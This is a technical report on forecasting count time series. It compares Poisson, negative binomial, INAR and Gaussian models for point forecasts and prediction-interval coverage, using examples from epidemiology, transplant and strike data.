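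The result for the mean is expected, because the INAR model and the Gaussian autoregression have the same mean equation. Their mean forecasts differ only through errors in estimating it. If each unit survives with probability 0.4 and new arrivals average 3, the INAR forecast after a count of 8 is 0.4 × 8 + 3 = 6.2. A Gaussian autoregression with a long-run mean of 5 and a weight of 0.4 gives 5 + 0.4 × (8 − 5), also 6.2. Quantiles also depend on the variance and shape of the distribution, which the Gaussian model gets wrong. It also does less well on simulated median forecasts when counts are low.

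Bisaglia and Gerolimetto (2015), in *Forecasting integer autoregressive processes of order 1*, found the opposite in a similar experiment. They simulated 2,000 series for each setting and rounded the Gaussian forecasts to whole numbers. With a survival probability of 0.9, an average of one new arrival and 500 observations, the one-step squared error was 1.8 for the INAR mean and 12.4 for the Gaussian autoregression.

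That second figure cannot be right for a properly computed forecast. The simulated series has a variance of 10, so always forecasting the long-run mean would give a squared error of 10. The estimated autoregressive weight averaged 0.89, close to the true 0.9, and a forecast with that weight should have a squared error of about 2, even after rounding. The Gaussian forecasts were probably not calculated as intended. In the paper's real example, daily visits to a website, INAR also had the lower squared error, 11.0 compared with 13.2, but the test had only six days.

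Very different count models can give the same point forecast. *The Negative Binomial INAR(1) Process under Different Thinning Processes* (2024) compares four models whose counts all have the same negative binomial distribution over the long run. Three of them have the same linear equation for the mean, and the fourth has a slightly curved one, but their forecast variances differ. For a series with a mean of 6, a variance of 18 and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring counts, two of the models both forecast 13 after a count of 20, but one has a variance of 24 and the other about 38. The difference comes from how units carry over to the next period. In the model with the smaller variance, each unit independently produces a random number of new units, which can be more than one. In the other, each unit either survives or disappears, and all units share a survival probability that changes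 from period to period.

### How much comes from the distribution

Each percentage below is how much the larger root mean squared error exceeds the smaller one. The Mumbai figure is for the data used in fitting, and the others are for test data.

| Comparison | What changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency arrivals, quadratic or proportional variance | Distribution | 2% |
| Dakar, log link, Gaussian or Poisson | Distribution | 2% |
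| Mumbai, negative binomial or Poisson | Distribution | 8% |
| Dakar, identity link, Gaussian or Poisson | Distribution | 13% |
| Toscana virus, negative binomial or Poisson | Distribution | 17% |
| Dakar, identity link, negative binomial or Poisson | Distribution | 32% |
| Dakar, Poisson, identity or log link | Mean equation | 17% |
| Fatick, Poisson, with or without weather | Mean equation | 33% |
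| Toscana virus, Poisson or SARIMA | Both | 52% |

The Toscana study doesn't show exactly how much of SARIMA's 52% advantage came from the distribution and how much from the mean equation, because nobody fitted its log-linear equation by least squares or its SARIMA equation with a count distribution. In Dakar, switching between Gaussian and Poisson with the same equation changed the error by 2% to 13%. If the effect was similar in Italy, at least three quarters of SARIMA's advantage came from the mean equation. The forecast for August 2025 also suggests that the mean equation mattered more, since most of the forecast's excess came from the term for the July count.

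The 17% difference between the two Toscana count models came from the distribution, but only through the weights it gave to errors. A better mean equation would probably have reduced the difference. When Poisson and negative binomial fits of the same equation give clearly different point forecasts, and the series is long enough to rule out chance, the forecaster should look for a missing predictor, a wrong link or a badly specified lag before choosing between the two distributions.

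## Poisson or negative binomial: the width and coverage of intervals

Poisson and negative binomial models with the same mean equation usually give similar point forecasts, but their intervals can differ greatly. Suppose a forecaster knows that the expected count is 10 and uses a Poisson distribution. Cutting off at most 2.5% of the probability at each end gives an interval of 4 to 17, which contains 97.5% of outcomes if the counts are Poisson. If they are negative binomial with α = 0.2, the variance is 30 instead of 10. Then 8.8% of outcomes fall below the interval and 9.6% above it, so its coverage is 81.6%.

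The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher mean.

| Mean | Poisson 95% interval | Coverage if counts are Poisson | Coverage if α = 0.2 | Correct interval if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 98.3% | 96.2% | 0 to 6 |
| 10 | 4 to 17 | 97.5% | 81.6% | 2 to 23 |
| 50 | 37 to 64 | 95.3% | 44.8% | 15 to 105 |

The error would be hard to notice at a mean of 2, but at a mean of 50 more than half of outcomes fall outside the Poisson interval. As the mean grows, the Poisson interval narrows relative to the mean, while the standard deviation of the negative binomial counts levels off at 45% of the mean (√α). The coverage of the Poisson interval would therefore approach zero.

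For large counts, if the variance is φ times the mean, a 95% Poisson interval extends about 1.96/√φ true standard deviations either side of the mean. Its actual coverage is then about 83% for φ = 2, 67% for φ = 4 and 46% for φ = 10.

### Daily infections in a German district

Stapper (2021), in *Count Data Time Series Modelling in Julia*, found a shortfall of this size in real forecasts of daily new COVID-19 infections in Limburg-Weilburg, a German district. In the model, the log of the mean depended on the counts one and seven days earlier, the previous day's mean, and infections in five neighbouring districts seven days earlier. Stapper fitted the model to data up to the end of November 2020, forecast the next seven days, then added one day of data and repeated the process, for 99 starting dates in all.

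Stapper used three versions of the model. Two were ordinary Poisson and negative binomial fits. The third, which Stapper calls quasi-Poisson, keeps the Poisson estimates of the mean and then chooses α to solve

Σₜ (yₜ − μ̂ₜ)² / (μ̂ₜ + αμ̂ₜ²) = n − m

where n is the number of observations and m the number of estimated coefficients. Its forecasts come from a negative binomial distribution with this α, so it has the quantiles that an ordinary quasi-Poisson model lacks.

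| Model | Root mean squared error, 1 day ahead | Root mean squared error, 7 days ahead | Inside 95% interval, 1 day ahead | Inside 95% interval, 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 29.5 | 27.9 | 46.5% | 49.5% |
| Quasi-Poisson | 29.5 | 27.7 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Negative binomial | 31.0 | 30.1 | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The Poisson point forecasts were as good as any, but the Poisson intervals missed about half of the outcomes. The full negative binomial fit had slightly larger errors, which Stapper suggests may come from estimating an extra parameter. They could also come from the different weights this fit gives to past errors. The quasi-Poisson version avoided both problems, which supports estimating the mean with a Poisson likelihood and adding the dispersion afterwards.

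The two wider sets of intervals may have been wider than necessary. With 99 forecasts, the coverage of a perfect 95% interval has a standard error of about two percentage points, so 97% is consistent with a correct model. But on the full series, Stapper estimated an α of about 0.7. At an expected count of 40, roughly the average in the test period, that implies an interval from about 2 to 130 and a median error of about 20 infections. The actual median error was about 10 for the quasi-Poisson version. A few very large forecast errors probably raised the estimate of α, which widened the intervals for every day.

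### Deaths in the United States

Kim, Lieberman and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models*, used daily US deaths from COVID-19 up to 15 May 2020 to forecast the cumulative total by 1 June. They started from a Poisson regression because deaths were rare relative to the population. They added an overdispersion parameter because the daily counts varied more than this model allowed. Their model approaches the Poisson regression as that parameter tends to infinity. They then used data up to 2 July to forecast the total by 16 July.

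Rarity alone does not make counts Poisson, because a change in reporting or in the spread of the virus affects many deaths at once.

The width of an interval for a cumulative total also depends on whether the rate deviates separately each day or stays too high or too low for the whole period. Suppose the forecast is 1,500 deaths a day for 17 days, or 25,500 in total, and the rate typically deviates from its forecast by 20%, so α = 0.04. The table gives approximate 95% margins.

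| Assumption | One day | 17-day total |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | ±76 | ±313 |
| Separate 20% deviation each day | ±590 | ±2,440 |
| One 20% deviation shared by all 17 days | ±590 | ±10,000 |

When all 17 days share one deviation, the interval for their total must be wider than when each day has its own, because separate deviations partly cancel. The intervals for single days are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who checks only daily coverage could still publish an interval for the total that is a quarter as wide as it should be.

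### Uncertainty in the coefficients

All the intervals calculated so far treat the mean and α as known. If n independent Poisson counts share the same mean and the forecaster estimates it by their average, the forecast error has variance

μ + μ/n = μ(1 + 1/n)

The first term is the noise in the next count, and the second is the error in the estimated mean. Kim and colleagues use this formula to widen their approximate Poisson intervals. For overdispersed counts, the same factor multiplies the larger variance. With 24 months of data, this factor makes the interval only 2% wider.

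A regression with many coefficients needs a wider interval, because the error in each estimate adds to the forecast variance. For months like those used for fitting, this error adds on average about m/n of the noise variance, where m is the number of coefficients and n is the number of months fitted. With twelve monthly effects and a trend fitted to 60 months, the variance rises by 13/60, or 22%, and the interval widens by about 10%. Error in the trend adds more variance as the forecast moves further beyond the data.

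Uncertainty in the mean matters much more for totals. If V is the variance of one month's count, the error in a forecast of the next h months together has variance

hV(1 + h/n)

For a yearly total forecast from two years of data, the factor in brackets is 1.5, so the interval should be 22% wider than one that ignores the error in the estimated mean. This error affects all twelve months in the same direction, as the shared deviation did in the example of deaths.

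Ordinary Poisson standard errors are too small for overdispersed data. In Stapper's model, the weight on the previous day's count has a standard error of 0.018 with the Poisson and 0.063 with the negative binomial. Using the Poisson standard error to widen a forecast interval for estimation error would therefore add too little width.

### Uncertainty in α

Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, tested how well intervals work when the forecaster must also estimate the dispersion. Their data were counts from independent groups, such as the untreated bacteria in successive toxicology experiments, not a time series. They simulated sets of 5 to 100 past groups, built an interval from each set and checked whether it contained a new count.

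Limits that assumed a Poisson variance covered as little as 58% of new counts. For φ = 5, the largest value in the simulations, the approximation above gives 62% coverage even with a known mean. Intervals that allowed for overdispersion and extended 1.96 standard errors on each side had much better coverage, but it was still below 95% with fewer than 20 past groups. When the mean was low, the few counts outside these intervals were nearly all above the upper limit because the distribution was skewed.

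They correct this by replacing 1.96 with multipliers found by simulation. The forecaster simulates thousands of data sets from the fitted model, each with one extra count to predict, and refits the model to each one. The forecaster then adjusts the multiplier for the lower limit until 97.5% of the extra counts fall at or above that limit, and adjusts a separate multiplier for the upper limit until 97.5% fall at or below it. Refitting the model accounts for uncertainty in both the mean and the dispersion. For overdispersed counts, coverage was close to 95% even with five past groups.

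One example has 66 control groups from a bacterial mutation test, with an average of 25 colonies and a variance about 3.2 times the mean. The limits are 16 to 34 for the Poisson model, 8 to 42 for the uncalibrated negative binomial, and 10 to 44 for the calibrated negative binomial. Calibration barely changed the width but moved the interval up by two colonies to allow for skewness.

A negative binomial interval requires a fitted model, and fitting can fail when there are few data and counts are low. In simulations by Menssen and colleagues with at most ten patients and very low event rates, R's standard negative binomial routine, glm.nb, converged for fewer than half of the data sets, and in the worst case for 24.5%. They calculated coverage only from the fits that converged. The quasi-Poisson fits had no convergence problems. A forecaster with a short series of mostly zeros may therefore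 be unable to get a negative binomial interval without using information from outside the series.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian model can supply that information through a prior distribution, which describes what values of the mean and dispersion are plausible before seeing the data. The forecaster draws many plausible pairs of mean and dispersion instead of using one estimate of each, simulates a count from each pair, and uses quantiles of the simulated counts as the ends of the prediction interval. *Bayesian credible and prediction intervals for the two-parameter negative binomial (NB2) model* (Hasan, Murshed and Hasan, 2026) tested such intervals on simulated independent counts with no trend or seasonality.

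With a mean of 1 and an α of 10, which is extreme overdispersion, the correct 95% interval runs from 0 to 10. The Bayesian intervals had an average width of 12.8 and coverage of 95.5% with 20 past counts, and an average width of 10.6 and coverage of 98.2% with 200. The interval for the average of the next ten counts was more than twice as wide with 20 past counts (9.3) as with 200 (4.2), again because errors in the estimated mean do not average out.

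The prior affected the width mainly when the data were scarce. Hasan and colleagues compared three families of priors with the same median and similar upper limits. For 20 counts with a mean of 5 and an α of 10, the average width of the interval for the next count ranged from 43 to 62 across the priors, but coverage stayed between 95.6% and 97.1%. With 100 counts and an α of 1, all three widths were close to 20. So a forecaster with two years of very irregular monthly data should try more than one prior before relying on the upper limit.

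Hasan and colleagues also report that intervals based on maximum likelihood were too narrow, but those results are doubtful. With 200 counts, a mean of 1 and an α of 10, the width of their likelihood interval for the mean implies an estimated variance of about 4.5, while the true variance is 11. Maximum likelihood should give a much closer estimate with so much data. A numerical problem in the fitting could explain the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence for preferring Bayesian intervals in long series.

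### Several steps ahead

Even with known coefficients, a Poisson INGARCH forecast is overdispersed from two steps ahead, as noted earlier, because the counts in between are still unknown. In a Poisson INGARCH(1,1) model whose current mean equals its long-run mean μ, the variance h steps ahead is

μ [1 + a² (1 + (a + b)² + (a + b)⁴ + … + (a + b)^(2(h−2)))]

for h of 2 or more. Each term is the effect of one unknown count on the final mean, and the effects of earlier counts have had longer to fade. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the variance is 1.09 times the mean two steps ahead, 1.22 times four steps ahead and 1.43 times twelve steps ahead. It levels off at 1.47, the long-run ratio.

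If the forecaster simulates the model forward, the intervals widen by the right amount without further correction. Using Poisson quantiles around the twelve-month mean would make the interval about 16% too narrow.

The extra width does not fix the coverage of a Poisson model whose one-step variance is too small. In Limburg-Weilburg, the coverage of the simulated Poisson intervals rose only from 46.5% one day ahead to 49.5% seven days ahead. The weight on the previous day's count was just 0.04, so uncertainty about that count added little to the width. Most of the shortfall in variance was already present one day ahead.

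Simulation adds a small error, because only 25 of 1,000 simulated counts lie above the 97.5% quantile. Huang reduces this error by simulating each path up to the week before the target, then averaging the paths' negative binomial distributions for the target week. Each path then contributes a whole distribution instead of a single count.

### A limit on the shortfall for neural networks

Huang's paper on neural negative binomial models also gives a lower limit on coverage. Suppose the fitted model gives an interval a probability of at least 95%. With a known constant size, the true coverage one step ahead is at least

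95% − C × |error in the log of the mean|

where C depends on the size and on the largest mean the model allows. If the size also has to be estimated, errors in it enter the limit too. For several steps, the limit combines the squared errors over all steps and locations and takes the square root. If the errors stay the same size, the possible shortfall therefore grows with the square root of the horizon, more slowly than if the errors simply added up.

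The limit is often too loose to be useful in practice. For one series with a largest allowed mean of 10 and a size of 5, the limit from Huang's formula is a shortfall of 14 percentage points when the forecast mean is 5% too low. The actual loss is only 0.3 points if the true mean is 10 and the forecast is 9.5, because the interval from 2 to 22 has a probability of 95.8% under the fitted model and 95.5% under the true one. The formula is more useful for showing that, in large samples, the shortfall must disappear as the estimates improve.

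That conclusion assumes that each count, given the past, is negative binomial. If the true distribution has a heavier tail, coverage would be wrong even with perfect estimates of the mean and size. The multi-step limit also assumes that locations are independent given their past. For Japanese disease counts, Huang's 95% intervals contained the national total in only 81% to 92% of weeks, because prefectures tended to be above or below their forecasts together.

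Getting the distribution's shape somewhat wrong may affect coverage less than getting its variance wrong. Hasan and colleagues generated counts from a Poisson distribution whose mean followed a lognormal instead of a gamma distribution, with the same overall mean and variance as the negative binomial. In the three settings they report for a mean of 1, Bayesian negative binomial intervals still contained the next count 97.0% to 98.7% of the time. However, this is a lenient test, because whole-number intervals tend to exceed their nominal coverage when the mean is low.

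Flexible models can also underestimate dispersion. In one of Huang's simulations the true size was 3, but with 250 observations the median estimate was 4.6, equivalent to an α of 0.22 instead of 0.33. A flexible mean function can fit some of the noise in the training data, which makes the residuals too small. The median estimate fell to 3.2 with 1,000 observations and stayed within 3% of the true size with 2,000 or more.

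### When α is too large

Overestimating α makes the interval too wide. If counts are Poisson with a mean of 50 and the forecaster uses α = 0.2, the interval is 15 to 105 instead of 37 to 64. The wider interval will contain practically every outcome, but a hospital could not use it to plan staffing.

Chance alone seldom causes an error this large. In 24 Poisson counts with a mean of 50, the standard error of α is only about 0.006. An event that the mean equation leaves out is a much bigger danger. Suppose 59 months are Poisson with a mean of 50, and a backlog of late reports produces a count of 200 in the remaining month. Fitting a constant mean and matching the variance gives an α of about 0.14, which makes every future interval nearly three times as wide. A separate term for the unusual month would bring α back close to zero. The interval would then not allow for another backlog, so the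 forecaster must decide whether one could happen again.

The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width, which puts the two mistakes on the same scale. The table gives expected scores for a mean of 10; lower scores are better.

| | Interval 4 to 17 (Poisson) | Interval 2 to 23 (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts are Poisson | 14.7 | 21.0 |
| Counts have α = 0.2 | 36.3 | 25.3 |

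Using the wrong interval raises the score by about 43%, whether it is too narrow or too wide. Coverage alone would miss the second error, because an interval that is too wide still contains enough of the observations.

### Testing for overdispersion

A likelihood ratio test compares the Poisson and negative binomial fits of the same mean equation. The statistic is twice the difference between their maximised log-likelihoods:

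LR = 2(log L_NB − log L_Poisson)

The 5% critical value for LR is 2.71, rather than the usual 3.84 for one added parameter, because α cannot be negative and the Poisson model is at the boundary, α = 0. When the counts are Poisson, their variation around the fitted means is below the Poisson level in about half of large samples. The estimate of α is then zero, and so is LR. In the other half, LR follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct p-value is therefore half the one from the ordinary chi-squared table.

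AIC selects the negative binomial if the likelihood ratio statistic LR is above 2, and BIC does so if LR is above log n. If the negative binomial gains 0.028 in log-likelihood per observation, as in the campylobacter example near the start of the report, AIC selects it from 36 observations onwards, the corrected test from 49 and BIC from 78.

Two series that Stapper reanalysed show how much the threshold and the mean equation can matter. They are monthly counts of submissions to animal health laboratories in New Zealand from 2003 to 2009, one for anorexia and one for skin lesions. Stapper fitted INAR models with Poisson or negative binomial arrivals, allowing extra zeros in both. The LR values below are calculated from the published AICs.

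| Series | LR with one lag | LR with two lags |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | 2.75 | 1.91 |
| Skin lesions | 7.66 | 5.56 |

For anorexia with one lag, the corrected test narrowly rejects the Poisson model, while the uncorrected test does not. Adding a second lag removes the evidence of overdispersion, because the better mean equation accounts for some of the variation that had looked like overdispersion. For skin lesions, the evidence weakens but remains. Forecasters should therefore choose the seasonal, trend and lag terms before testing for overdispersion.

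### Organ transplants in the United States and Italy

In *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks*, Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) used BIC on a much larger scale. They modelled weekly organ transplants from January 2014 to October 2024, separating living from deceased donors. For the total counts, they fitted 108,040 models with different distributions, lags, link functions and predictors, and kept the one with the lowest BIC for each series. The selected models were Poisson for transplants from living donors in Italy, both in total and for kidneys alone, and negative binomial for every other series.

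The estimates of α are small but not negligible, because the means are large. The last column shows the approximation from the start of this section, calculated from the estimated variance at the average count.

| Weekly transplants | Mean | α | Variance divided by mean | Approximate coverage of a Poisson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, deceased donors | 613 | 0.0050 | 4.1 | 67% |
| US, deceased donors, liver | 159 | 0.0011 | 1.2 | 93% |
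| US, living donors | 124 | 0.0287 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Italy, deceased donors | 67 | 0.0384 | 3.6 | 70% |

An α of 0.005 would not visibly change the interval for a product that sells two units a week. For US transplants from deceased donors, leaving it out would put the weekly count outside the interval about one week in three.

The choice between the Poisson and negative binomial models was close for Italian living donors. That series averaged 6.3 transplants a week, and its mean squared error was about 17% above its mean. The excess was almost the same for US livers, where the negative binomial had the lower BIC. With about 560 weeks of data, the negative binomial would be favored at an excess of roughly 10% under the corrected likelihood ratio test and roughly 15% under BIC, so either model was defensible. The choice hardly matters here, because a 17% higher variance widens the interval by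 only 8%.

The pandemic may have raised some of the estimates of α. US transplants collapsed mainly between late March and early May 2020, but the models represent the pandemic as a lasting change from January 2020, so they treat much of the collapse as noise. The intervals contained 94% to 97% of the weeks used for fitting, which suggests that any excess width was modest.

Filosi and colleagues also checked forecasts up to 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. The reported coverage is always either 100% or what a single miss would leave, which is 75% over 4 weeks, 88% over 8 and 92% over 12. Each test therefore appears to have covered only that many weeks. Even a perfect 95% interval has a 19% chance of at least one miss in four independent weeks and a 46% chance in twelve, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether the intervals are the right width. The researchers also did not forecast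 the same weeks with the Poisson version of each chosen model, which would have tested BIC's choice directly.

Forecasters can compare Poisson and negative binomial intervals using rolling forecasts, if there are enough of them. At each successive starting date, the forecaster fits both distributions with the same mean equation and forecasts the next few periods. Stapper's 99 starting dates were ample to reject intervals with 47% coverage, but would be barely enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 95%. Forecasts several steps ahead overlap, so their errors are related and the effective number of tests is even smaller. With fewer than about 100 forecasts, the average logarithmic score is usually a better guide than coverage, because every outcome contributes to it, not only the few that fall outside the interval.

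## Gaussian or count model: low counts and strong seasons

The Spanish hepatitis study treated a mean of 10 as large enough for a Gaussian model. This rule of thumb is based on the shape of the distribution, since Poisson counts become more symmetric as their mean grows. But a Gaussian model with a constant σ² also assumes that every month is equally variable, which is false when the season is strong, however large the counts are. Low counts and strong seasons therefore need different remedies.

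### Simulated counts

The simulations in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes* compare Gaussian forecasts with the best possible ones. Homburg and colleagues started with a Poisson INAR model, whose survival probability equals the correlation between neighbouring counts. They approximated it by a Gaussian autoregression with the same mean, variance and correlation, and rounded its median forecast up to the next whole number. They then divided the expected absolute error of this forecast by that of the true median. They could calculate the ratio exactly because they knew both distributions.

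With a correlation of 0.8 and a mean between 1 and 5, the Gaussian medians had 1.5 to 3 times the unavoidable error. The ratio fell towards 1 as the mean grew but was still noticeably above 1 at a mean of 10. The ratio was also lower for weaker correlations and for forecasts further ahead.

For the 95% quantile, they measured the expected excess, the average amount by which the count exceeds the forecast, counting zero when it does not. The Gaussian quantiles were mostly too high. At means up to 10, their expected excess was generally less than half that of the true quantile, so a planner using them would hold more stock than the 95% level requires. This error shrank much more slowly than the median error as the mean grew. But when arrivals were overdispersed (negative binomial), the Gaussian quantile became too low at larger means, because the normal distribution has a lighter upper tail.

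They repeated the test with estimated parameters, using 1,000 simulated series for each setting. The fitted Poisson INAR model gave exactly the true median in at least 60% of series in every setting, while the Gaussian model did so in as few as about 30%. For the 95% quantile, the lowest shares were about 40% for the Poisson model and 30% for the Gaussian. When the mean is 10 or less, they advise using a count model for high quantiles, and for medians too unless the correlation is low.

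### Rounding up a forecast of 1.02

Rounding up accounts for much of the median penalty. Suppose a series has a mean of 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the last count was 1. The Gaussian forecast is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.02. The true median is 1, but rounding 1.02 up gives 2, which has three times the expected error of a forecast of 1. The table repeats the calculation for larger means.

| Series mean | Last count | Gaussian forecast | Rounded up | True median | Error ratio after rounding up |
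|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 2.02 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5.1 | 5 | 5.02 | 6 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 10.1 | 10 | 10.02 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |

At means of exactly 1, 2, 5 and 10, the Gaussian forecasts would already be whole numbers and the ratio would be 1.

Rounding to the nearest whole number gives the true median in every row, and would do so at any mean from 1 to 10 in this setting. The exact calculations set the last count to the median of the series, and a Poisson median is always within 0.7 of the mean. With a correlation of 0.8, the Gaussian forecast is therefore within 0.14 of the true median. So rounding up, not the Gaussian distribution, causes the entire penalty of 1.5 to 3 times.

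According to a footnote in the study, earlier work by Homburg found that rounding up and rounding to the nearest number gave similar results for medians, but rounding up was better for high quantiles. The finding for medians does not hold for strongly correlated series with low counts. The finding for high quantiles may still hold, so a forecaster might round medians to the nearest number and round high quantiles up.

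With a correlation of 0.8, simple exponential smoothing had a smaller median error than the Gaussian autoregression at all means up to 10, even though the autoregression had the right equation for the mean. Rounding may also explain this result, because the smoothing forecasts were rounded, apparently to the nearest whole number, while the autoregressive forecasts were always rounded up.

Overdispersion causes an error that no rounding rule can fix. In one of the study's examples, the series has a mean of 5, a variance of 20 and a correlation of 0.33, and the last count is 4. The Gaussian forecast is 4.67, which rounds to 5 under either rule, but the true median is 3 because the distribution is skewed. The expected absolute error of forecasting 5 is only about 9% higher than that of forecasting the median. For a forecaster who wants the mean, the unrounded 4.67 is correct.

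### Monthly strikes in the United States

Intervals for low counts can also be acceptable if the expected count does not vary too much. Weiß, Homburg and colleagues (2021), in *On PMF-Forecasting for Count Processes*, give the example of major strikes in the United States, which averaged 4.9 a month from 1994 to 2002 with a variance of 7.9. Their Poisson model is an INGARCH model without the past mean, and its estimates imply

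μₜ = 1.81 + 0.636 yₜ₋₁

In 2003 the monthly strike counts ranged from 0 to 5. From February to December, the Poisson model's expected counts ranged from 1.8 to 5.0, and the upper limits of its 95% intervals ranged from 5 to 10. A Gaussian autoregression with the same means would have a constant standard deviation of about 2.2, based on the variance and correlation of the series. In whole numbers, its upper limits would range from 6 to 9 and would stay within one strike of the Poisson limits. Both sets of intervals contain all eleven counts.

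One short example cannot show that Gaussian intervals are safe at this level. In a large simulation study, *A performance analysis of prediction intervals for count time series*, Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2021) found that Gaussian intervals did considerably worse than intervals from count models. Overdispersion, extra zeros and trend all clearly affected the intervals' performance. The strike counts were only mildly overdispersed, and the model needed neither a trend nor a seasonal term.

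### Trend and season in the simulations

The 2019 study also simulated Poisson counts with a trend and a yearly wave that both multiplied the mean. It compared the correct Poisson model with a Gaussian regression with a linear trend, a yearly wave and autoregressive errors. The table gives results for 250 months with a baseline mean of 7.4. The strong season makes the peak about 3.5 times the trough, and the trend raises the mean by 0.2% a month. Extra error is the percentage by which the median forecast's expected absolute error exceeds the minimum.

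| Series | Extra error, Poisson | Extra error, Gaussian | Exactly right 95% quantile, Poisson | Exactly right 95% quantile, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend or season | 0.2% | 3.8% | 77% | 55% |
| Strong season | 0.7% | 6.3% | 68% | 21% |
| Strong season and trend | 1.3% | 8.4% | 49% | 11% |

The season adds only a few percentage points to the Gaussian median error, but it more than halves the share of correct 95% quantiles. These shares exaggerate the practical damage because they treat a quantile that is wrong by one unit the same as one that is wrong by ten. The expected excess is more informative. With both trend and season, it averaged 1.65 times its correct value for the Gaussian quantiles and 1.12 times for the Poisson quantiles. Without either, the Gaussian ratio was 0.86. On average, the Gaussian quantiles were therefore too high in a steady series and too low in a growing,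 seasonal one.

Some of this error arises because the Gaussian regression's mean equation added the trend and seasonal effects, whereas the true process multiplied them. Homburg and colleagues did not fit the regression to the logs or square roots of the counts, though either would have come closer to the true process.

They also tried a SARIMA model, which usually did considerably worse than the regression. It had no moving-average terms, so it carried all of last year's random error into this year's forecast. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about SARIMA models with a seasonal moving-average term, such as the one for hepatitis in Spain.

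### Toscana virus in winter and summer

SARIMA had the smallest forecast errors for the Italian Toscana virus data, but its residuals have a single standard deviation of 6.06 cases for the whole year. Its 95% limits one month ahead are therefore 11.9 cases either side of the forecast in every month. The table compares these limits with Poisson and negative binomial intervals for the same expected counts, using the published α of 0.143 and leaving out impossible values.

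| Expected cases | Gaussian, σ = 6.06 | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 16 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| 30 | 19 to 41 | 20 to 41 | 10 to 59 |

In a winter month with 0.5 expected cases, three cases would be unusual under both count models. Up to 12 would fall within the Gaussian model's upper limit, so a health office that used that limit as an alarm would miss almost any winter outbreak.

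At the summer peak, the Gaussian interval is almost the same as the Poisson one. If the negative binomial variance is right, both are far too narrow. At a mean of 30, the negative binomial standard deviation is 12.6, about twice the Gaussian one, and the Gaussian interval would contain only 65% of outcomes. The two standard deviations are equal at a mean of about 13, but a series with such a sharp season passes through that level only briefly.

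Average coverage could hide both errors. Suppose two months a year have an expected count of 30 and the other ten are quiet enough that the Gaussian interval almost always contains the outcome. Coverage over the year is then (10 × 100% + 2 × 65%) / 12, or 94%, which looks nearly perfect. Checking coverage separately for high and low forecasts would expose the problem, but even ten years of data would contain only 20 peak months.

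The summer comparison depends on an α that comes from a doubtful mean equation and may be too high. If α were 0.05, the standard deviation at a mean of 30 would be 8.7, still more than 40% above the Gaussian one. The winter comparison hardly depends on α, because at a mean of 0.5 both count models have a variance close to the mean.

### Why larger counts do not help

Suppose counts are Poisson with a mean of 20 in half of all months and 180 in the other half. A Gaussian model with the correct means and a single σ² would have a standard deviation of 10, the square root of the average variance. The true standard deviations are 4.5 in the quiet months and 13.4 in the busy ones. The Gaussian 95% interval contains practically every quiet month but only 86% of busy months, so its average coverage is 93%.

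Multiplying both means by 100 changes none of these percentages, because all the standard deviations grow tenfold. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 18,000 is very close to normal, yet one busy month in seven still falls outside the interval. For a seasonal series, the forecaster therefore has to consider the ratio of peak to trough as well as the size of the counts.

A Gaussian model can avoid this error if its variance changes with the season. One way to do this is to use the square-root or log transformation described earlier, and another is to estimate a separate σ for each calendar month. With ten years of data, each estimate would have a standard error of about 24%, so some smoothing across neighbouring months would help.

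### When a constant variance affects the trend

A constant variance can also distort the estimated mean. Schafer and Matteson (2023), in *Locally Adaptive Shrinkage Priors for Trends and Breaks in Count Time Series*, tested several ways of recovering a trend that moves quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They simulated negative binomial counts with an α of 1, 0.1 or 0.001 (practically Poisson), in series of 200 or 500 observations, with 100 series for each setting.

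They fitted the same kind of flexible Bayesian trend with three distributions: a negative binomial for the raw counts, a Gaussian for the raw counts, and a Gaussian for the logarithm of the count plus one. The negative binomial model's 95% intervals had consistent coverage across settings. In most settings, the Gaussian intervals for raw counts contained the true trend far too rarely. The Gaussian model of the logarithm did better when the data were close to Poisson.

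These intervals are for the underlying mean, not for future counts, so they do not directly measure forecast coverage. They do show how a wrong variance can affect a point forecast. The Gaussian model for raw counts produced trends that were too smooth, and Schafer and Matteson suggest this happened because it treated part of the movement in the mean as noise. A single σ² makes this mistake more likely. If busy periods have raised σ to 10, for example, a rise in the mean from 2 to 6 looks like random variation.

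The negative binomial model also had the smallest error in the trend on average, and its advantage was greatest in the shorter and more dispersed series. The comparison favored this model because its distribution matched the one that generated the data. Both Gaussian models gave some negative lower limits. This can happen even on the log scale, because converting back to counts involves subtracting the 1 added before taking logs.

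### Malaria in Sri Lanka

The Sri Lankan malaria data allow a comparison almost as clean, which is rare for real series. Briët and colleagues fitted their negative binomial version of SARIMA and a Gaussian SARIMA model with the same lags to all 408 months of cases in Gampaha District from 1972 to 2005. For the Gaussian model, they transformed the counts with the Box-Cox power described earlier. The average relative error of the median forecasts was 0.388 for the negative binomial model, 8% lower than the Gaussian model's 0.423.

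This error was measured on the data used for fitting, and the two mean equations differed slightly because one used logarithms of past counts and the other used Box-Cox values. Still, the difference in error is within the range that changing the distribution produced in other studies.

The predictive distributions differed more, especially when malaria became rare. In the last 50 months, when every monthly count was below 35, the negative binomial distributions matched the outcomes much better than the Gaussian ones, which had longer upper tails in the final year. Over the whole series, neither model was fully satisfactory, and the lower bounds of the negative binomial intervals were too low on average.

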